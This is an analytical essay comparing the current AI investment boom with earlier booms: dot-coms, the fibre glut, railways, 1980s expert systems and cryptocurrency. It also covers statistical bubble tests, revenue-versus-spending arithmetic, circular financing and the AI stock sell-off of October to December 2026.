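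Online shopping grew quickly from a small base. In the last quarter of 2004, Americans spent $18.4 billion online, up 22.1% from a year earlier, while total retail sales rose 8.2%, according to Census figures in SGB. In the second quarter of 2008 they spent $34.6 billion online, according to MarketingCharts' *US Retail E-commerce Sales Up 2.9% in Q2* (2008), but that was still only 3.3% of retail sales, more than eight years after the Nasdaq's peak.

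The internet therefore fits both the survival claim and the gradual integration claim very well. Odlyzko argued during the boom that "Internet time" was a myth and that most new online services, like older inventions, took about a decade to spread widely. Investors were right that people would shop online, but many needed it to happen in two or three years.

### How many dot-coms survived

When asked informally, people tend to guess that about 90% of dot-coms failed, according to a business magazine excerpt on CIO Index.

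Goldfarb and colleagues obtained 1,142 funding requests that entrepreneurs had sent to a single venture capital fund in the north-eastern United States. The fund never backed most of them, so the sample avoids the usual bias toward companies that became famous or raised money. After removing proposals that didn't depend on the internet, had incomplete data, or never led to a working website with something to sell, they followed the remaining 788 firms through 2004 using archived web pages and news records. A firm counted as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the original service. Firms whose websites still loaded but were no longer maintained counted as failures.

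By this measure, 48% of dot-coms survived. On average, about 14% closed each year after 1999. American car makers closed at a rate of 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, and 21% a year during the shakeout of 1910–11. The tyre industry lost 30% of its firms in 1921 alone. The dot-coms therefore closed at about the normal rate for firms in a new industry, or perhaps a little more slowly.

The result doesn't depend on one fund's mail. The excerpt on CIO Index also describes a separate study of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses, 55% of which were still active at least two years after September 2002.

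However, the survival rate falls to about 38% if one includes the 205 internet proposals that never became businesses. The survivors also include 57 firms that had been acquired, some of them perhaps in distress. Most survivors were small, with only 16% ranking among the 100,000 most visited websites. Firms with venture capital did not survive significantly more often than firms without it.

Investors also gained little from the firms' survival. Of the firms, 138 had each raised at least $3 million. By 2004, half of those had closed and 17 had been sold or had gone public. Goldfarb and colleagues estimated that investors in the firms that had closed, been sold or gone public earned a combined return of −44.5% a year, under assumptions generous to the investors. The other 52 were still operating as private companies, and nobody knew what they were worth.

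This is a reason to doubt Sharma's prediction that very few AI start-ups will survive, though not a conclusive one. A small website could stay online for years at almost no cost, but a start-up built on another company's language model has to pay for every request.

### Where AI resembles the fibre boom

Hardy quotes an industry analyst who put the engineering lifetime of fibre at 25 or 30 years. Magorian, a network engineer, wrote in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023) that the vast majority of the long-distance fibre from the boom should still be usable. An investor who bought dark fibre in 2002 could leave it unused until 2006 and still have most of its life left. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a buyer who waited that long for demand to recover might be left with very little. The buildings and power connections around the chips last longer, which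 makes them more comparable to the trenches dug for fibre.

But even long-lived equipment can become worthless if something better replaces it. Around 2002, operators shut down TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, because of its low capacity rather than wear. A single colour of light on the newest cables could carry about 18 times as much as all of TAT-8.

Leftover fibre was also cheap to own. An unused strand draws no electricity, and even a busy backbone cost little per customer. In 2002, Odlyzko calculated that a broadband user needed about 20,000 bits per second of long-distance capacity on average, which cost around $3 a month. Fibre can sit unused until there is demand for it, whereas a data centre needs paying customers every month to stay open.

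Most builders of AI data centres are in better financial health than the long-distance data carriers of the dot-com era. Most of those carriers went bankrupt because they had borrowed heavily and had no other large business to fall back on. The hyperscalers do have such businesses, so the carriers' closest equivalents are the neoclouds, and perhaps the labs. Dot-coms also needed far less money than AI developers do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI giving you dot-com déjà vu?*, an opinion piece from March 2026, points out that AI developers have to earn back the cost of their data centres as well as their software.

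Demand is the most encouraging difference. Carriers built fibre for traffic that did not exist, whereas demand for tokens, by Sevilla's account, seems to be outgrowing supply. However, Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked for WorldCom, defended the company's growth claims as an honest description of the demand it saw from its customers. Many of those customers were internet providers ordering capacity for growth they expected, so their orders were weak evidence of what the public would eventually pay for. AI labs' orders for computing may have the same weakness.

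Forecasts of shortage can also come from people with something to sell. In spring 2002 the fibre maker OFS Fitel estimated that peak traffic was ten times the average. It multiplied Merrill Lynch's figure for average use, 10.7%, by ten and concluded that carriers would run out of capacity by winter. Merrill Lynch thought a multiple of five or six was more realistic. A year later, announcements of new undersea cables had virtually stopped.

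A shortage can also end because the technology improves. Better equipment contributed much more to the fibre glut than new cables did. If developers can get the same answers with a fraction of the computing, existing data centres could supply far more than planned, and their owners would need demand to grow just as fast.

### Did the leftover fibre cause the later growth?

Perez argues that bubbles fund networks. In a popular version of this argument, the cheap fibre left over from the crash made the later internet possible. If this is right, a glut of AI data centres might do the same for language models.

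The timing gives this argument only weak support. Traffic was doubling every year before the glut and kept growing at about that rate after the glut began. Extra capacity also did not reliably create extra traffic. Odlyzko examined the link between SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, and the United States. From 1996 to early 2001, the link's capacity grew 165% a year and its traffic 88%. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, traffic grew faster for only a short time. Later expansions, when the link was less congested, made no visible difference.

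The long-distance network was not the obstacle for most households. Odlyzko argued in *Internet growth myths* that a glut of long-distance fibre would make other constraints more important, especially the "last mile" between the network and the customer. Few investors had overbuilt that part. When people got fast connections at home, they began to use up the spare long-distance capacity. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* reported that the number of broadband lines worldwide grew 37% in 2005, to 209 million, and linked the activation of unused ("dark") fibre to this growth. On this account, growth in use brought the leftover fibre into service more than the leftover fibre caused growth in use.

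Cheap capacity still helped. The Los Angeles to New York line had cost nine times as much in 2000 as it did in 2002. If long-distance capacity had still cost nine times as much in 2002, Odlyzko's $3 a month would have been $27, enough to put off many households. Better equipment would have lowered prices even without a glut, though probably more slowly. The glut also let carriers serve years of growth without raising money for new cables when hardly anyone would lend to them.

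A glut of AI computing could affect use more than the fibre glut did. Long-distance capacity was a small part of the cost of getting a household online, but computing is a large part of the cost of running a language model, so cheaper computing could lower prices for users directly. The benefit would probably end when the chips wore out.

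## Railways, canals, earlier AI booms and cryptocurrency

The internet kept growing through its crash, but other technologies fared differently. Britain's railways kept running after their investors lost heavily, while canals were useful until railways replaced them. Most of the AI companies of the 1980s disappeared, though some of their methods became part of ordinary software. Cryptocurrency prices recovered within a few years, and people still disagree about what cryptocurrency is good for.

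### Britain's railway mania

Railway shares in Britain more than doubled in price between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, by which time promoters had submitted 562 new railway schemes to Parliament. *Democratising Speculation*, a chapter of Quinn and Turner's book *Boom and Bust* (2020), explains that interest rates were at a historic low and that investors could buy shares by paying only part of the price at first. Many middle-class people bought shares for the first time.

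*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that the best-known index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, while the network more than doubled in length. The last column below multiplies miles by revenue per mile and is approximate, because many lines opened partway through a year.

| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
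| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3 million |
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1846 | 3,142 | £3,300 | £10.4 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1848 | 5,127 | £2,560 | £13.1 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

The railways' total revenue was about 74% higher in 1851 than in 1845, when share prices peaked, and it dipped only in 1849. Revenue per mile, which mattered more to investors, fell by more than a third.

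Promoters typically promised that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, a return of 10% before running costs. The new lines cost about £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500, a return of 2.5% to 5%. The East Anglian Railway, an extreme example, cost more than twice its estimate per mile. In 1855, after years of service, its revenue per mile was still more than a third below the forecast, and it was paying its ordinary shareholders no dividend. But very few railways went bankrupt, because Parliament limited how much they could borrow.

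In 1848 Arthur Smith published a pamphlet claiming that railways made no profit and paid dividends out of new investors' money, so the dividends would stop when new investment did. By the early 1850s new investment had almost ceased, but the major lines still paid dividends, though smaller ones than before. People who suspect that AI revenue mostly circulates among the companies themselves are making a similar claim, and a crash would test it in the same way.

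Even well-run railways joined the expansion. Campbell and Turner argue in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* that established companies promoted new routes and merged with others to defend their positions, not because they were badly managed. The BIS economists' model of AI investment describes similar competition.

In *The Railway Mania of the 1860s*, Odlyzko calls the British railway mania of the 1840s an investment disaster that nevertheless gave the country a nationwide network of great utility. Quinn and Turner consider the mania a deeply inefficient way to build that network, and too wasteful to count as useful. Both views can be right if Britain was better off with its railways than without them but could have built a similar network for much less. Heavy losses weren't inevitable, since investors in an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, earned above-market returns. Their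 success shaped attitudes in the 1840s.

### Canals and the risk of replacement

A technology that survives a crash can still be replaced by a better one. Perez dates the collapse of Britain's canal mania to 1793 and the start of the railway age to 1829, so canals built during the mania had more than thirty years before railways became serious competition. Later canals had less time, and EconoFact points out that railways made even those built in the first half of the nineteenth century redundant. Such replacement hurts the old network's owners much more than its users, who switch because the new one serves them better.

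If a new kind of AI replaced language models, more of the old investment might remain useful than when railways replaced canals, because the new AI might run on existing chips and reach people through the same apps. Data centre owners could then keep their tenants while the developers of language models lost their investment. This assumes that the new technology would need similar hardware, which nobody can know in advance.

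Companies sometimes survive a crash by switching to another technology. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio manufacturer, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, even adjusted for dividends. By then RCA was making most of its money from television.

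### The AI boom of the 1980s

The closest precedent for language models is an earlier boom in AI software called expert systems. These programs make decisions by applying rules collected from human experts. MYCIN, a well-known example, diagnosed blood infections. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed the experts, turned their reasoning into rules, and corrected the rules when the program made mistakes. Software companies sold "shells", which could process rules but came without any. Other companies sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language then used for most AI research.

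Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985. The most famous system, XCON, turned customers' orders into manufacturing plans for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Governments also spent heavily. Japan funded a national computing project, and the United States responded with a military one.

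In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a worst case in which every start-up failed, governments and large companies lost interest, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid mentioning AI. Some people were already calling this an "AI winter", and it was happening by the end of the decade.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reported that a market once forecast at $4 billion had turned out to be about a tenth of that size. Gill found that companies had stopped using most of the early expert systems between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Many were abandoned because users hadn't accepted them, their developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because they had failed technically or economically.

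Maintenance was a particular problem because companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts found they needed other scarce experts to maintain them. In 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few companies could sustain a team that large. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time and also came from university and company laboratories. They became standard business software and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies.

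Customers were often happy with expert systems, although none of the four best-known vendors exists today. Expert Systems Strategies, a trade newsletter of the period, reported that companies using the systems had grown steadily more confident over three years and had found that the technology worked. But a shell sold without rules was a poor product, because collecting the rules was the expensive part. Lisp machine makers lost their market to companies such as Sun, which sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers at far lower prices.

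The techniques themselves had varied fates:

| Technique | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Rule processing | Oracle and other database makers added it as a feature |
| Shells | They became available on ordinary PCs, for use alongside other software |
| Ways of organising knowledge | They influenced object-oriented programming, now a standard way to write software |
| Neural networks | Researchers continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and later produced today's AI |
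| Stand-alone expert systems | Companies abandoned most of them |
| Lisp machines | Buyers abandoned them for cheaper general-purpose computers |
| Lisp as the main language of AI | Programmers largely replaced it with languages such as C++ and Java |

The central component, which vendors called an expert system shell or inference engine, is now called a rules engine, as Software Memories' *AI memories* explains. The systems that remained often had routine roles. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found very little use of the technology, much of it in such roles.

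The field of AI took about two decades to recover, at least in the United States and Britain. Between 1995 and 2010, nobody won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI. In South Korea, by contrast, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

This history supports the gradual integration claim, since the most successful methods became parts of other software. It gives weaker support to the survival claim, because companies abandoned many systems that worked. Language models avoid part of this problem. They learn from existing text instead of needing rules written for each subject, and one provider can maintain a model for all its customers. They also have a much wider market. Senator cites a figure that 78% of organisations use AI in at least one part of their work, whereas research laboratories bought most of the specialised machines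 of the 1980s. But many companies now build their own systems around a language model. These systems still need maintenance, and companies could drop them for the same reasons that Gill found.

### Cryptocurrency

Critics often cite cryptocurrency as a boom that left little behind. Bitcoin rose from $555 in August 2016 to $19,783 in December 2017, then fell to $3,263 within a year, according to *Book Review* (Despain, 2021), a review of Quinn and Turner's book. This fall of about 84% was worse than the Nasdaq's after 2000, but Bitcoin recovered in about three years, reaching a new high of $29,280 by the end of 2020, while the Nasdaq took fifteen years.

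The recovery in bitcoin's price is poor evidence that the boom produced anything useful. A bitcoin pays its owner no income, so renewed confidence is enough to restore its price. The economist Nouriel Roubini, who called cryptocurrency the "mother of all scams" in 2018, did not change his mind when the price rose again. The rise could have been another bubble. According to a CFA Institute review of Quinn and Turner's book, it had all the ingredients the book associates with a bubble: assets that are easy to trade, easy credit and widespread speculation.

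Defenders of cryptocurrency can point out that it survived a crash that many people expected to end it. They can also argue that excitement is productive. Big Think argues that bubbles in general are productive because a shared vision of the future brings people and money together, so advances in different fields happen at once rather than one after another. It cites the near-fanatical belief of Bitcoin's supporters as an example of the commitment a bubble can inspire.

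Commitment is evidence only that people worked hard on something. To show that the cryptocurrency boom left something useful, its defenders would need evidence of use, such as payments that people could not easily have made otherwise, or software that other industries adopted. People were using railways and the internet even while investors in them were losing money. Use is also easier to judge for language models than for cryptocurrency, because customers buy a model's tokens to get work done and cannot resell them to speculators.

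### The booms people remember

Railways and the internet come easily to mind because they succeeded, so anyone who picks past booms from memory is likely to conclude that the technology usually survives. Histories of bubbles also tend to leave out booms that never burst. American health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then kept rising for another three years.

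Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to avoid choosing only famous bubbles. They compared 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them. Radio had a boom and a bust, while Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation at all in insulin, despite its dramatic medical benefits. They concluded that a bubble is more likely when:

- nobody knows who will make money from the technology, or how;
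- investors can buy shares in companies that depend heavily on it;
- a persuasive story about its future brings investors' beliefs into line;
- many inexperienced people are investing.

They then tested this explanation on thirty more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's study helps explain why bubbles form, but it can't show how often bubbles leave something useful. They took their 58 cases from research on technologies that economists already considered important, so failures had little chance of entering the sample.

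*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, which covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, has the same limitation. About 73% of them had bubbles, according to *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a summary from INFORMS, the association that publishes the research. The other 27% or so became important without a detectable bubble. Shares in the innovating companies beat the market when measured from the start of a bubble to its end, so early investors could do well even if people who bought at the peak did not.

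Quinn and Turner chose their cases by price, which makes it easier to include failures. In *The Bubble Triangle* (2020), they require prices to rise by at least 100% in under three years and then fall by at least 50% within three years. New companies or securities must also have entered the market during the boom. This rule excludes the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, which produced no wave of new companies and had a negligible economic impact. They list twelve bubbles, from 1720 to 2015.

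Four of the twelve bubbles were explicitly connected to new technology: British railways in the 1840s, British bicycles in the 1890s, American shares in the 1920s (cars, radio, aeroplanes and electricity), and the dot-coms. People still use all of these technologies. By this count, useful technology survived a third of the twelve bubbles, and all four of those that involved new technology.

The second figure rests on only four cases, so it supports the survival claim less strongly than it seems to. Price data are also more likely to exist for industries that grew large, and Quinn and Turner acknowledge that they may have missed bubbles for lack of data. Their list omits the AI boom of the 1980s, in which much of the money came from governments, large companies and private investors. Including it would make the record more mixed, since most of the businesses failed and only parts of the technology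 lasted.

### What separates lasting from wasted investment

*Predicting Bubbles* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) argues that useful bubbles begin with a new technology and involve little borrowing, while destructive ones begin with politics and involve heavy bank lending. The bicycle bubble fits the useful type well. No financial crisis followed it, and many of the unprofitable and bankrupt bicycle firms moved into other kinds of manufacturing, which added to Britain's industrial capacity.

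However, it is often hard to say what started a bubble. Despain thinks that financial innovation did more than government policy to cause both the Mississippi bubble of 1720 and the American housing crisis of 2008. The railway mania is also hard to classify because, although it involved a new technology, Quinn and Turner trace its beginning to an Act of Parliament. The part of the rule about borrowing is more convincing. Fortune (2021) argued that bubbles can leave positive legacies, but that the damage is likely to outweigh them if the losses reach the banks. The AI boom is moving toward the destructive type as its builders borrow more.

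Low borrowing limits the damage to everyone else, but a technology remains useful only if someone is willing and able to keep it running once investors stop paying for it. Railways met this condition because fares covered their running costs. Many expert systems did not, even when they worked, because each needed its own specialists.

Equipment is more likely to last if it earns back its cost before a cheaper alternative appears. Railway track had decades to do this, while Lisp machines had only a few years. *AI's double bubble trouble*, by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, estimates that about a third of AI capital expenditure goes into short-lived assets such as Nvidia's chips, which can run the most advanced work for only about three years. Azhar and Warren add that this rapid loss of value might make investors more disciplined, since they can't count on returns in the distant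 future to justify their spending.

Rents and servers became much cheaper in and around San Francisco after the dot-com crash. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) recalls that people could then build technology because it met a need or delighted them, without investors demanding growth above all else.

London's experience with electric lighting was much worse. In 1879 Charles Brush lit the main square of Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. Wealthy local investors funded his company, mostly intending to keep their shares, and no bubble formed. In London, small investors could buy shares and wait up to two weeks to pay. Shares in companies using Brush's system boomed there, then fell sharply in the spring of 1882. With encouragement from gas companies, Parliament later passed a law that slowed the adoption of electric light. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, London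 stayed dark well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had electric lighting.

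## Market data on an AI bubble and the sell-off of autumn 2026

Bubbles, such as the one in railway shares, are easy to identify after prices have fallen. Researchers have also tried to identify them while prices are still rising, by studying how prices move, what followed similar rises in the past, and whether income can justify the investment. These methods gained practical importance in autumn 2026, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly half its market value in just over six weeks.

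### How statisticians date a bubble

In an ordinary market, a share price behaves roughly like a random walk, which means that today's price is yesterday's price plus an unpredictable shock. Statisticians allow for other possibilities by writing:

today's price = δ × yesterday's price + shock

If δ (delta) is exactly 1, the price is a random walk. If δ is above 1, growth is explosive, because each rise makes the next one larger. With δ at 1.01 and no shocks, a $100 share gains $1 on the first day and $2 a day by the time it reaches $200, about 70 trading days later. A bubble should look like this, because it has to keep growing to last.

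A statistician dates a bubble by estimating δ from the early part of a share's price history, then adding one day of prices at a time and re-estimating it until the data end. The bubble starts when the estimate becomes too high for a random walk to plausibly explain, and ends when the estimate falls back far enough.

In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) applied a version of this test to the daily share prices of twelve companies from 2018 to 2026, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC. Older versions assume that shocks stay about the same size, so they can wrongly classify a turbulent period as explosive growth. For 2022–2026, the older test found bubbles in eleven of the twelve companies, while the new one, which allows for changing volatility, found them in six.

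Their rule for the start of a bubble multiplies the estimated excess, δ − 1, by the number of days of data, n. The product must stay above log(n)/10 for two months. After 1,000 trading days that threshold is about 0.69, so δ must exceed roughly 1.0007. For the end of a bubble, the product must stay below a threshold five times higher for a month. They use the higher threshold because a price in the middle of a bubble should produce much larger values.

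| Shares | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index, 1990s | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 or January 2024 | August or September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Still under way in spring 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still under way in spring 2026 |
| Micron | October 2025 | Still under way in spring 2026 |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–2026 | None found | – |

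Nvidia has two sets of dates because the paper's charts and text disagree. Either way, the end of its "bubble" did not badly hurt shareholders. The shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 by November 2024, after the supposed collapse, and reached their all-time high in October 2026. In this test, a bubble ends when growth stops being explosive, even if the price never falls. The test also looks for only one bubble per share, so it could not have reported a second one at Nvidia.

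The results are weaker than a list of dates suggests. In simulations, the test detected about 97% of bubbles that began a fifth of the way through the data, but only about 65% of those that began halfway through. When Sarkar and Wells estimated δ over all of 2022–2026, only Micron's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 1.

Another problem, which better statistics can't solve, is that prices can grow explosively because profits are doing so, as Wang and Chen point out. Nvidia's episode began around an unexpectedly good earnings report and faded when analysts stopped raising their forecasts so quickly. Sarkar and Wells take this match with the news as support for their dates, but we would expect the same match if investors were responding sensibly to profits. The test is good evidence that some AI shares rose in an unusual way, but it can't show that they rose too far.

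### What usually follows a steep rise

Another approach is to look at what happened after comparable rises. The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable strong decline, and doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this with American share prices going back to 1926. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They then checked whether prices fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

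They call such a fall in prices a crash, regardless of what happens to investment. In the table below, a further boom means a gain of at least 40% over two years, above the return on safe government debt.

| Rise over two years | American cases | Followed by a 40% fall | Followed by a further boom | Foreign cases | Followed by a 40% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
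| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

For comparison, an American industry picked at a random date had a 14% chance of such a fall, and a foreign one 24%.

Fama was right about average returns. American industries that had doubled in value gained an average of 7% over the next year and nothing over two years, roughly in line with the market. But the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% over two years, while the other 19 gained 46%.

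Even investors who correctly expected a crash could have lost money by betting on it. Where prices did crash, they first rose another 30% over six months, on average. Software shares met the criteria in March 1999, rose another 59% over eleven months, and then fell 60%.

These odds look more precise than they are. Eight of the 21 American crashes come from two events, the 1929 crash and the dot-com crash, and the last row is based on only 15 American cases. The foreign results are reassuringly similar, but many countries had the same booms at about the same time.

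These odds are for whole industries, so they don't apply directly to single companies such as Nvidia, whose shares rose about eightfold in under two years, or Broadcom, another chipmaker, whose shares rose about sevenfold in three. A group of AI chipmakers may well have met the criteria, which would put the chance of a 40% fall at about even or higher. The Nasdaq as a whole rose too slowly to count, only roughly doubling between 2020 and 2025.

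Greenwood and colleagues also looked for signs that separate the run-ups that crashed from the rest. Growing volatility, heavy issuance of new shares, an accelerating rise in prices and especially large gains among young companies were all associated with a crash. Sales growth did not help distinguish the two groups in the American data, though it helped somewhat abroad. This matters for AI because its defenders rely heavily on rapid sales growth.

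### Putting the evidence together

Since every test has a blind spot, Wang and Chen propose combining them in five steps:

1. Measure how much of a company's business really depends on AI.
2. Estimate the company's fundamental value under several scenarios.
3. Test for explosive growth in the share price, and in the price relative to sales or estimated value.
4. Measure hype, new share issues and private funding.
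5. Check whether capital expenditure can pay for itself.

The third step improves on testing prices alone, because if a company's share price and sales both rise eightfold, the ratio between them stays the same and the test finds no bubble. The fifth step catches the opposite case, in which sales look healthy only because customers are still spending investors' money.

An analyst would then place each part of the industry in one of four classes. A "buildout" has large investment and plausible income to support it, and a "boom" has more uncertainty but improving fundamentals. "Bubble risk" means prices are rising faster than fundamentals, while a "fragile bubble" also depends on continued outside finance and has worsening economics.

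Wang and Chen have proposed tests but not yet run them, so their verdict of "localized bubble dynamics" is a judgement based on evidence published as of May 2026. Examining each part of the industry separately is still useful, because a chipmaker with large profits and a start-up with almost no revenue can fail for different reasons.

### Can revenue pay for the spending?

For the fifth step, Wang and Chen give a simple condition:

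annual AI revenue ≥ capital expenditure ÷ L + running costs + r × capital invested

Here L is the number of years the equipment lasts and r is the return investors require. The first term covers the purchase price, the second covers the cost of running the machines, and the third covers the investors' return.

A Goldman Sachs model that Wang and Chen cite puts AI-related capital expenditure at about $765 billion in 2026, rising to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. Suppose the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years and investors want 8%. If running costs are in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates for a one-gigawatt site, the revenue needed in the first year is:

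$153 billion + $18 billion + $61 billion ≈ $232 billion

If the equipment lasts only three years, the total is about $334 billion. The required return falls in later years as the owners recover their capital, but each new year of spending requires a return of its own.

By comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $67 billion a year. Anthropic is only one seller, and only part of its revenue reaches the owners of data centres. Nobody outside the companies can add up the whole industry's AI revenue, because firms often report it together with revenue from ordinary cloud services or software. Some of the return may also come from better-targeted advertising, which no one would record as AI revenue.

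Nvidia's sales can't fill the gap between AI spending and AI revenue. The company reported record revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres. Builders are buying enormous quantities of chips, but these purchases are a cost that AI revenue has to cover, so counting them as AI revenue would be circular.

On these figures, the spending makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly while the equipment lasts. That doesn't prove overinvestment, because Anthropic's revenue has been multiplying, and even a few more years of much slower growth than that could close a gap of this size.

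### Borrowing and circular deals

More of the spending now depends on lenders. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the total exceeds what some large governments borrow, including Britain's, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank thinks borrowing on this scale may be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

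The $4 trillion exposure that the Bank estimates includes some commitments that are not debt, such as guarantees. A hyperscaler pays nothing on a guarantee if the company it backs pays its bills, but takes on a debt if that company fails. Such a failure is most likely during a wider slump in AI, when the hyperscaler has other problems as well.

Circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, has a similar weakness. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of work by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on the subject, reports 14 such deals since 2023. Companies received about $300 billion in equity investment and $650 billion in debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. Even if they used all of this funding to meet those commitments, they would need about $450 billion more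 from customers or new investors.

To see why this worries the IMF, suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for a tenth of an AI lab, and the lab promises to buy $15 billion of chips. If the lab's customers spend less than expected, the lab cuts its order to $5 billion and its value halves. The chipmaker then loses both $10 billion of expected sales and $5 billion on its investment. A supplier that hadn't invested in the lab would lose only the sales. Anyone who lent to either company because of the deal is also less likely to be repaid.

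Circular financing also makes good years look better, because a boom can benefit both parties to a deal. The Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and expects this to make problems more likely to spread.

### The sell-off, October to December 2026

Nvidia's shares reached their all-time high on 6 October. A week later the IMF warned that disappointing AI profits could set off a fall in prices.

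Anthropic held its initial public offering on Thursday 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised about $81 billion, the most of any such offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The share price reached $115.10 shortly after trading opened and closed up 17%.

The next day was one of the worst of the sell-off. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 14%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 3.7%. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% to $88.91. By then Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in value since its peak, although it had just reported strong earnings and raised its 2027 revenue forecast.

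The table uses Bomey's figures for the fall since 6 October, and figures from Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, for the last week and the year to date.

| | 6 October to 20 November | Week to 20 November | 2026 to 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −47.5% | – | −32.7% |
| Nasdaq | −17.9% | – | – |
| S&P 500 | −11.6% | – | – |
| Oracle | – | – | −48.1% |
| CoreWeave | – | – | −44.8% |
| Intel | – | – | −39.0% |
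| Meta | – | −12.6% | – |
| Alphabet | – | −10.3% | – |
| Microsoft | – | −7.5% | – |
| Amazon | – | −7.4% | – |

The columns can't be compared directly. Nvidia's two figures imply that its shares had gained about 28% in 2026 before October, so someone who bought in January lost much less than someone who bought at the peak. Oracle's and CoreWeave's losses built up over the whole year, so some may have come well before the sell-off.

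Borrowing made the falls worse. An investor who holds $100 of shares, half of them bought with a loan, has only $30 of their own money left after a 20% fall. If the lender requires the investor's own money to make up half the value of the shares, they must sell $20 of shares while prices are falling to repay part of the loan. The Bank of England found that hedge funds amplified the price moves by reducing their debts, but that this had little effect on other markets.

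By 26 November Morningstar was reporting a partial rebound, after a week in which Nasdaq companies had lost more than $4 trillion. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing but were about 45% above that price on 4 December, according to Fortune. This implies a price of roughly $120, higher than any on the first day. Anthropic had recovered unusually well. Nvidia needed a much larger rise to recover, because a share that has fallen 47.5% must rise by 90% to regain its earlier price.

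### What investors were reacting to

Bomey mentions several causes, and they have different implications for AI.

The most general explanation for the sell-off was doubt that AI spending could continue at its current pace. If investors had concluded that future revenue would not cover the cost, that would support the overinvestment claim, at least as a description of what investors believed.

Credit was also becoming more expensive. Higher interest rates hurt AI companies particularly badly because they expect to earn so much of their income far in the future. If investors require a return of 9% a year instead of 8%, a dollar due next year loses about 1% of its present value, while a dollar due in ten years loses about 9%. Vamvakidis and Wu attribute the rise in government bond yields to higher energy prices, worries about public debt and, in some countries, strong growth. Share prices can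 fall for these reasons even if investors' views about AI stay the same.

In November's midterm elections, American voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres. Moratoriums hurt companies that sell chips for new data centres, but they could help owners of existing ones, since customers would have fewer alternatives. If Nvidia's shares fell for this reason, it would suggest less building, and possibly less overbuilding.

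A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to his departure, and on 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was examining the company's accounting. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but because Nvidia invests in its own customers, questions about its accounts are partly about whether demand for AI chips is as strong as it looks. Politicians in both parties were also paying closer attention to export controls, which could reduce Nvidia's foreign sales.

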